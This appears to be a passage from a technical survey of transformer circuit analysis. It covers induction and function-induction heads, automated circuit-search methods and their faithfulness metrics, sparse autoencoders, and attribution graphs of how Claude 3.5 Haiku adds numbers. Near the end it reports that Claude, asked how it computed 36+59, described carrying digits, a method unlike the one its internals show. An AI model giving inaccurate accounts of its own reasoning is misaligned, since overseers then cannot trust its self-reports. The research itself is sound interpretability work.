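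At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network, but few-shot performance was about the same. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did better on tasks from Todd's group, but it also had the earlier and stronger induction heads. Therefore, only the smaller models provide evidence that extra induction failed to help.

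The snippets also replaced some natural text, which may have cancelled out a benefit. At every size, the models trained with the snippets predicted ordinary text less well.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the tasks from Todd's group.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
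|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained with snippets depended less on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced several heads that can stand in for one another. But removing random heads improved the smallest natural-text model by 17%, which suggests that these numbers are noisy. The researchers also didn't exclude function vector heads when removing induction heads, so some of the damage may come from losing heads that act as both.

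Attention heads may not be the most important parts of a model even for simple copying. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the top induction head from several small models and, separately, the whole MLP block in the same layer. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP block lowered it by 2.16.

The comparison is uneven. An MLP block is much larger than one head, and removing it may simply break the model. Other induction heads can also keep working after the top one is removed. The comparison still suggests that copying, like name completion, relies on MLPs that an account based only on attention heads leaves out.

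### Off-by-one addition

Some heads combine features of both mechanisms. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the examples imply that the answer is 7. They used path patching to compare these prompts with ordinary addition in Gemma-2 9B, and found three groups of attention heads. They interpret the circuit as follows:

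1. At the "=" in each example, early layers have already worked out the ordinary sum, such as 2. At the answer that follows, such as 3, previous-token heads attend back to the "=" and register the discrepancy.
2. At the final "=", what they call function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and write "add one" into the residual stream.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum to produce the answer.

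The first two steps resemble induction, but the heads carry forward a change to apply to the new sum instead of a token to copy.

Gemma answered 86% of the problems correctly with 16 examples in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. The same replacement in six random heads had little effect.

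They also tested whether these heads carry something like a function vector. They added the heads' outputs to the residual stream on a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete with "3". Each head contributed a different part of the function. One promoted the next number, another promoted all larger digits, and a third suppressed the original number. Together, the outputs of nine heads shifted the model towards "4".

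Gemma also used the six heads for other tasks that involve a shift, including adding two, shifting multiple-choice answers by one letter, and a simple cipher. Removing the heads reduced accuracy on all the tasks, though the model still solved some of the multiple-choice and cipher problems.

The heads also helped with addition in base 8, but there the model seemed to be using a shortcut. In base 8, 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48, so the model has to change both digits of the base-10 answer. On problems like this, it changed both digits only 16% of the time and neither digit 68% of the time. The heads appear to supply an adjustment such as "add two" without reliably applying the rule for when to use it.

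In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29–31, while the function vector heads that Todd's group found are before layer 20, so the two sets don't overlap. A ranking based on one-step tasks such as translation can therefore miss heads that perform the second step of a two-step task. The circuit that Ye and colleagues found is also incomplete, since it didn't fully pass their tests of faithfulness and completeness.

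### Four algorithms in a small transformer

It is hard to know which procedure a large language model follows on a given prompt. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a two-layer transformer for which they could work out the possible procedures in advance. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities. Given a sequence from one chain, the model had to predict the next state.

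The researchers identified four algorithms, two that work on any chain and two that recognise a chain seen in training. In the example sequence A B A C A B A, the next state is still to come.

| Algorithm | Prediction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Count states | A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7, from how often each has occurred | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the first MLP makes the prediction |
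| Count transitions | B 2/3, C 1/3, from what followed each earlier A | The first attention layer attends to the previous state, and the second performs induction |
| Recognise the chain from its states | The memorised probabilities for what follows A in that chain | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the MLPs retrieve the probabilities |
| Recognise the chain from its transitions | The same, but with the chain identified from pairs of states | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages them, and the second MLP retrieves the probabilities |

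Gibson and colleagues found the circuits by ablating one edge at a time and measuring the change in the model's predictions. Each algorithm had its own sparse circuit, and with minor alterations, models restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance. But the whole graph has only six main parts, so finding a sparse circuit in it is less impressive than finding one in GPT-2.

The last circuit uses a task vector. If λ(*s*, *t*) is the encoding of state *s* followed by state *t*, the task vector after *n* such pairs is their average:

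$$\text{task vector} = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}$$

The second MLP combines this vector with the current state to predict the next state. When the researchers patched the vector from one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities. This is much clearer evidence of what the vector does than researchers usually have for a language model, because here they know the exact probabilities each task should produce.

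The circuit the model used depended on the number of chains and the length of training. The model always began by counting states. With fewer than about 94 chains, it went on to memorise them. With more, it abruptly learned induction, which also works on chains it has never seen. The researchers estimate that with up to roughly 7,000 chains, enough further training would make it switch from induction to recognising memorised chains. This switch loosely resembles the change in language model heads that begin with induction and later carry function vectors, although the toy model's task vectors work only for the chains it has memorised.

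The threshold of 94 depends partly on how quickly the model learns each circuit. When the researchers made the model learn the induction circuit more slowly, without changing its architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the model the identity of the chain each sequence came from, it rose about tenfold. Two models with the same architecture and training data can therefore end up with different circuits, depending on which circuit forms first.

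## How automated search finds subgraphs and scores them

Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit by hand, patching one group of heads after another. This is slow in a graph of 32,491 edges and much slower in a larger model. Conmy and colleagues divide such work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a measure of success. They then decide what counts as a node, and finally patch the model repeatedly to remove connections the behaviour doesn't need. Search algorithms automate only the last step. Researchers still have to choose the prompts and work out what the remaining parts do.

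### Removing edges one at a time

The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues built, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Go to the unvisited node nearest the output.
2. Take one edge into that node and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Leave all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model. If the edge made little difference, remove it for good. Otherwise put it back.
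4. Repeat for the node's other edges, then move on to the next node.

If *G* is the full model and *H* is the current subgraph, ACDC removes an edge *e* when

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over the prompts, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.20. The search removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.23, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.30. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

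Each decision depends on the ones before it, so the order of the tests can matter. When Conmy and colleagues searched for an induction circuit in a two-layer model, testing the heads in a different order gave worse results. ACDC also needs a separate run of the model for every edge. One search on the name task took only 8 minutes because the researchers had not split each head into queries, keys and values, but some searches on the full graph took several hours.

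### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these separate tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from node *u* to node *v* the score

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts. *L* is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt. The score multiplies the change in the signal by the loss's sensitivity to small changes at that point. All edges into *v* share one gradient, because the input to *v* is simply their sum. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every edge in the model. The researcher then keeps the edges with the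 largest scores, ignoring the sign.

EAP estimates the effect of patching each edge linearly, but the true effect is often nonlinear. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects of patching the edges. EAP also can't use the KL divergence from the intact model as its loss, because EAP takes gradients at the intact model, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is therefore zero.

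A gradient can also be zero at an edge that matters. To deal with this, Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs a prediction depends on. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradient over the blends:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

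Here *s* and *s′* are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues used *m* = 5, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP but still fast.

An invented case with three edges shows how the methods differ. Each edge carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Edge A adds 3 to the logit difference directly. Edges B and C feed an MLP block that adds 2 if either of them is active, so

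$$\text{logit difference} = 3a + 2\min(1,\, b + c)$$

The full model scores 5 and the fully corrupted one scores 0. For edge A, the signal changes by −1 and the gradient of the loss is −3, so EAP's score is 3. For B and C, the sum *b* + *c* is 2 on the clean prompt, well into the flat part of the function, so the gradient is zero. EAP-IG also takes the gradient at blends where *b* + *c* is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is −2 at 0.4 and 0.8 and zero at 1.2, 1.6 and 2, which averages to −0.8.

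| Edge | Loss added by corrupting it alone | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

EAP finds only A, so its circuit has a faithfulness of 3/5, or 0.6. EAP-IG finds all three. If ACDC tests B before C, it removes B, because C alone is enough to preserve the output, and then has to keep C. If it tests C first, it removes C and keeps B. Either way, its circuit is perfectly faithful but leaves out an edge that the model uses. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer where either of two inputs was also enough. ACDC recovered one of the two inputs, while a gradient-based ranking of heads recovered neither.

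### Learning which edges to keep

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the search as a training problem. The method freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1. An edge with a mask of 0.7 carries 70% of its clean signal and 30% of its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, using a cutoff such as 0.5.

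Because the masks change together, the method can account for how edges interact. But it needs much more memory. Each node receives its own blend of earlier outputs, so the model has to store each output separately instead of keeping one running sum.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on a version of the name task with 30 sentence templates. Every circuit kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, and every search ran on one H100 GPU.

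| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Lower divergence is better, and guessing at random between the two names would give 0.69. By this measure, both older methods did worse than guessing. This makes the paper's main comparison somewhat less impressive, in which edge pruning matched an ACDC circuit that had 2.65 times as many edges. That ACDC circuit was about the size of the one in the table, so it was probably a poor one to compare against.

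DiscoGP, a 2025 method, also learns masks but sets removed edges to zero. Chen and colleagues explain that this is meant to produce circuits that can run on their own, without the information that corrupted activations still carry. DiscoGP can mask individual weights as well as edges, and its training objective rewards circuits whose removal leaves the model unable to do the task.

### How small the circuits are

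Besides the name task, the usual test is the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years such as "1517 to 15". Michael Hanna and two co-authors worked out the circuit for this task by hand in 2023. Early components respond to the "17", attention heads in the middle layers pass this information on, and MLP blocks 8 to 11 raise the logits of larger numbers. In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in "01", so almost no two-digit ending is too small. The score is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones.

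| Task and search | Edges | Share of all edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, by hand | 1,041 | 3.2% | Logit difference 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model |
| Names, edge pruning | about 1,100 | 3.4% | KL divergence 0.25 |
| Names, masks in the style of DiscoGP | 1,158 | 3.6% | Right name in 100% of sentences |
| Greater-than, by hand | 262 | 0.8% | Probability difference 0.72, against 0.84 for the full model |
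| Greater-than, ACDC | 68 | 0.2% | All 68 edges are in the hand-found circuit |
| Greater-than, edge pruning | about 75 | 0.2% | Probability difference 0.44 |

The rows use different prompt sets and ablations, so they give only a rough idea of size. Conmy and colleagues built the two hand-found circuits in the table from earlier descriptions, and had to decide which edges some of those descriptions implied.

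The smallest circuits lose much of the model's performance. Bhaskar and colleagues chose to illustrate the 75-edge circuit because it was small enough to draw, but it keeps only about half of the probability difference that GPT-2 small achieves in the other studies. Hanna and colleagues studied two close variants of the task, about prices and number sequences, and needed 300 and 200 edges respectively to reach at least 85% faithfulness.

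The largest model in these studies is CodeLlama-13B, with 3,872,820 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs to search it for circuits that evaluate expressions such as "(not False and False) or True". When the prompt contained an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% right, compared with 82% for the full model. When it contained three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25% right, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

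These circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges, compared with 3% for names in GPT-2 small, but the number of edges is about the same. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so a circuit of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a larger model. The count matters more than the share for understanding a circuit, and a thousand edges is still a lot. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of theirs. In it, one head attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and they conjecture that a later head uses the result to evaluate the expression.

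### Comparing the search methods

Early comparisons measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had already found. By this measure, EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks. But hand-found circuits contain mistakes, and a circuit with most of the same nodes can still fail completely to reproduce the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found name circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%.

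A single missing edge can disconnect much of a circuit from the input. In a task where the model must choose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which nearly everything later in the model depends on. As a result, many of the heads it selected had no connection to the input. After the researchers removed these disconnected parts, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. EAP-IG scored the edge highly and avoided the problem.

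EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks in GPT-2 small, and the pattern held in GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It isn't clear that the blending itself helps, since averaging the gradients from only the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well on every task except noun agreement. EAP-IG also didn't always beat slower methods. On the name task, circuits found by patching each edge soon passed 0.8 faithfulness, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference.

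The MIB benchmark, from Mueller and colleagues, ranks search methods by faithfulness rather than by overlap with known circuits. For each method, researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, which the benchmark uses to build the circuits. MIB plots faithfulness against circuit size and takes the area under the curve, so a method does well if even its small circuits are faithful. Developers can test their methods on a public test set, but the ranking uses a private one.

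According to Makou and colleagues, the version of EAP-IG that blends input embeddings has the best average score on MIB, with other gradient-based methods not far behind. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked especially well in a competition that used MIB. The benefit of filtering suggests that some of what a single search returns is noise.

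In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) extended DiscoGP from text to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. They also reduced its memory use, which had grown with the square of both the number of blocks and the number of heads per block. Surprisingly, their circuits often performed better than the full model.

A control experiment suggests that choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of training a network. The task was to tell 15 vowels apart. Wav2Vec 2.0, with its weights frozen and a simple classifier trained on top, got 55.3% right. A circuit with 3.1% of the model's weights and 0.6% of its edges got 85.6%. The same search on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about speech, produced a circuit that got 74.3%.

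Wei and colleagues point to the gap between 74.3% and 85.6% as evidence that the search also draws on what the model learned in training. That is fair, but a high score from this kind of search still can't show by itself that the model was already using the circuit. This is less of a concern for methods that mask only edges, because they have far fewer settings to adjust.

### How the ablation changes the score

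Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into a faithfulness test. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six. Three of the seven appear here:

| Choice | Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Name circuit (Wang and colleagues) | ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| What the patch replaces | Nodes | Nodes | Edges |
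| Replacement value | Clean run | Average | Corrupted run |
| Token positions | Specific ones | Specific ones | All |
| Direction | Restore | Damage | Damage |
| Parts patched | The circuit | Everything else | Everything else |

They then varied these choices while keeping the circuit fixed, using the name circuit, the Python documentation circuit and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays. Faithfulness was highly sensitive to changes that look like minor details. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the name circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which lets information through many connections that aren't in their diagram. (Makou and colleagues measured a similar gap on a copying task and found that it could reach 85 percentage points of accuracy.)

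Published figures for the name circuit show a milder version of this. The circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test. It recovered about 79% when Conmy and colleagues ablated edges, though they also used fewer sentence templates.

The direction of the test matters because it changes which routes the clean signal can take. If a researcher runs the clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit. If the researcher instead runs the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's components, their clean signal can spread through any later part of the model. A circuit that is missing important connections could therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

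The corrupted prompt also partly determines what the circuit has to do. On the name task, Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John", so "Mary" and "John" still appeared at the start of both prompts. The disabled edges can then still supply both names, and the circuit only has to carry the information about which one was repeated. Two circuits for "the same task" may therefore have to do different things. Miller and colleagues argue more generally that the best circuit depends partly on the ablation, and they don't think any one ablation is correct.

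The search results also depend on the ablation method. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC once replacing ablated activations with corrupted ones and once replacing them with zeros. Their tests included two tiny transformers whose correct circuits are known exactly because a tool called Tracr compiled them from programs. The scores below are areas under an ROC curve, roughly the probability that a method ranks an edge from the known circuit above one from outside it. Random ranking would score 0.5.

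| Circuit to recover | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Tracr program that computes a proportion | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Tracr program that reverses a list | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Replacing activations with zeros gave perfect results on the compiled programs but near-chance results on name completion. A researcher who had tuned the method on the compiled programs, where the correct subgraph is known, would therefore have chosen the wrong setting for GPT-2.

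Even the zero point of the scale varies from task to task. In a test where GPT-2 small has to name the country for a given capital, its logit difference was 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference between the right country and the wrong one has a logit difference of 0, and the usual formula gives it a faithfulness of

$$\frac{0 - (-6.72)}{6.12 - (-6.72)} = 0.52$$

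On the name task, with Hanna and colleagues' prompts, the corrupted logit difference was 0.03, so a circuit with no preference between the names scores about 0. A faithfulness of 0.5 can mean half of the ability or none of it, depending on the corrupted logit difference.

### Failures inside an average, and scores above 1

Faithfulness is usually an average over many prompts, so good results on some can make up for failures on others. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of ten prompts. One circuit has a difference of 3.2 on all ten. Another has 4 on nine and −4 on the last, where it gives the wrong answer. Both circuits average 3.2, which is 0.8 of the full model's average.

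In the CodeLlama results, the circuit for prompts with an instruction was only 2.75 percentage points less accurate than the full model, but it gave the same answer as the model on just 90% of the prompts. If both always answered "True" or "False", the circuit got about 6% of the prompts wrong that the model got right, and about 4% right that the model got wrong, so it doesn't explain the model's mistakes on that 4%.

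Scores above 1 arise in a similar way, when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. When Conmy and colleagues had their search methods maximise the logit difference on the name task, some circuits reached differences above 15, against about 4 for the full model. With that objective, ACDC didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. With KL divergence it found them, but only at a threshold so low that the circuit grew to 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported.

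Conmy and colleagues therefore recommend the KL divergence, which can't fall below zero and counts any departure from the full model's predictions as an error, even one that improves the answer. Hanna and colleagues use the logit difference on some tasks and the probability difference on others, but rank edges by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful. Neither approach fully solves the problem, since the average KL divergence can still be low when the subgraph does very badly on a few prompts.

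A very high faithfulness score may also just mean that the circuit is too small. One of the sentence-processing circuits in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* scored 3.48. Faithfulness for these circuits moved towards 1, though unevenly, as the researchers added more features. Reporting faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes, as MIB does, shows this trend.

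### Stricter tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues replaced the single score with statistical tests of three properties. An ideal circuit preserves the model's behaviour, includes everything relevant to the task, and has no unnecessary edges. Circuits built into a model by design fit this ideal, while those discovered in trained models met it to varying degrees.

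A circuit can fall short of the ideal and still be useful. For example, a circuit that recovers 95% of the behaviour on every prompt will fail a strict test of equivalence to the model, given enough prompts. But papers often describe circuits as though they fully had all three properties, which these results don't support.

Researchers can also report results under several ablations. If a circuit works when the activations outside it are replaced with corrupted ones but fails when they are set to zero, it may depend on information that all the prompts share. However, zeros can also break the model, so failing that test alone is hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library makes it quick to run many versions of the test.

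Comparing a circuit with random ones of the same size is useful for judging how much damage removing it does, but it's a weak test of whether the circuit is sufficient on its own. A random 1% of the edges will rarely form a working path from the input to the output, so almost any deliberate search should do better.

A harder control is to run the same search on a scrambled model. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps its activations at a similar scale. They then used each search method to look for subgraphs that reproduced the original model's predictions. All the methods did better on the real model. But a method that learns masks over nodes could also make some progress on the scrambled one, especially when it ablated with zeros, so part of its success came from the search itself, as with the random speech network.

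A search may also pick edges that happen to suit its examples, and testing on new prompts guards against this. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work usually scored circuits on the prompts used to find them. They searched for name circuits with 200 training examples and another 200 for validation, then tested on 36,084 others. The test examples came from the same 30 templates, so the test shows only that the circuit works on more sentences of the same kind. Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

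## Neurons and learned features as the units of a subgraph

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. These units keep the graph small, but they may be too coarse to explain much. One MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and including the block in a circuit doesn't show what any of them contribute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues add in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that large components play many unrelated roles across different kinds of text. This could be one reason Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit did.

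Single neurons are the obvious finer unit, but many also seem to serve several unrelated functions. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for years many looked for other units instead.

### Superposition and learned features

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space that is spread over several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept has its own pattern of activation:

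$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A later layer can detect a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's pattern. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the next nonlinearity can discard the negative values. When B and C occur together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the dot product is only 0.5 for each of them. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its activation alone is little help in identifying which one is present.

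A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *x* from that list:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

Here *g* is a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the matrices and the *b* vectors to reconstruct *x* accurately with few active features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this technique to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, *x* − *x̂*, is an uninterpretable error term.

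### Circuits of learned features

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which use these features as nodes. One of their test tasks was subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reuses the task and describes the search:

1. Run the model on both prompts, and use autoencoders to split the activations into features and error terms.
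2. Score each feature much as EAP-IG scores an edge, but average the gradient over blends of the feature's own two values instead of the embeddings.
3. Keep the features with the highest scores, along with any error terms that pass the same threshold.
4. Mean-ablate all the other features and measure faithfulness.

The edges get similar scores, based on how strongly one feature affects another.

A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a person can read the circuit as an explanation. A replication on GPT-2 small, published in August 2026, tested for this readability on five ordinary prompts and got a negative result. It scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the loss, then followed the strongest edges backwards. The table compares the model's top prediction with the words that the highest-scoring final feature promoted.

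| Prompt | Top prediction | Words the feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | Computer code |

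The researchers counted only the first and fourth features as matching the prediction. Tracing these two further back didn't help, because in both cases the strongest inputs from earlier in the model were two features with no clear meaning and one that seemed to represent casual exclamations.

Five prompts in one small model can't show that the method never works, and judging each circuit by a single final feature is a strict test. "Jordan" could easily come from a feature for Michaels' surnames combined with others for basketball, much as factual recall seems to add up several partial signals. The failure earlier in the graph is harder to excuse, because the graph is meant to show why the final features are active. The researchers blamed autoencoders that approximate one layer at a time and suggested that features spanning several layers would do better, but they didn't test this on GPT-2.

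### Attribution graphs

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had built such features in 2025. Its cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream and predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks, so its features can stand in for the MLPs' neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

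where $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer *k*, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds what they write to layer ℓ. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only 50% of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.)

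To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up for whatever the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the numbers the model divides by when it rescales the residual stream, at their values on that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

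$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s*, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If these are 3, 2 and −1, its input is 4.

The result is an attribution graph. Even for a short prompt it can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group similar features by hand, and the published diagrams show these groups.

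### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of the method because it is possible to check what each feature does on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". It has two main paths that run in parallel:

- **Approximate size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
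- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

Late in the model, the two paths combine. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup table features, because they map a combination of inputs to a property of the sum. They also show why the model needs them. Suppose a feature should detect that two numbers add up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first number contributes *u* to its input and the second contributes *v*, then

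$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. So no feature can detect the sum in a single step, and the model has to detect particular combinations first.

The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98. The size path still put the answer in the nineties, but the last digit now matched 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91. The paths are somewhat separate, but the graph doesn't predict the exact effect of every change.

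The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in other kinds of text, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is better evidence that the feature is reusable than the original sum alone, because the prompt contains neither 1959 nor a request for a sum.

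When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is quite different from the method the graph shows.

### One algorithm or many heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues had already studied arithmetic at the level of neurons and described it as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, a model does addition with many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than with a single algorithm. A neuron might respond when one of the numbers is in a certain range, or when the result has a certain last digit. The model produces the right answer because many of these rules support it.

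Ameisen and colleagues found matching features and largely agree. Almost none of the features represented the full answer until the last layers. Their graph adds the connections, which show simple heuristics feeding into more precise ones. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit addition, so addition in general involves many more features than the small, simplified graph for one sum.

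Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and reached a more unified account of addition. Their "Clock" algorithm computes the sum's remainder after division by several numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and combines the results. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as rough and precise versions of this method, though some, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit it.

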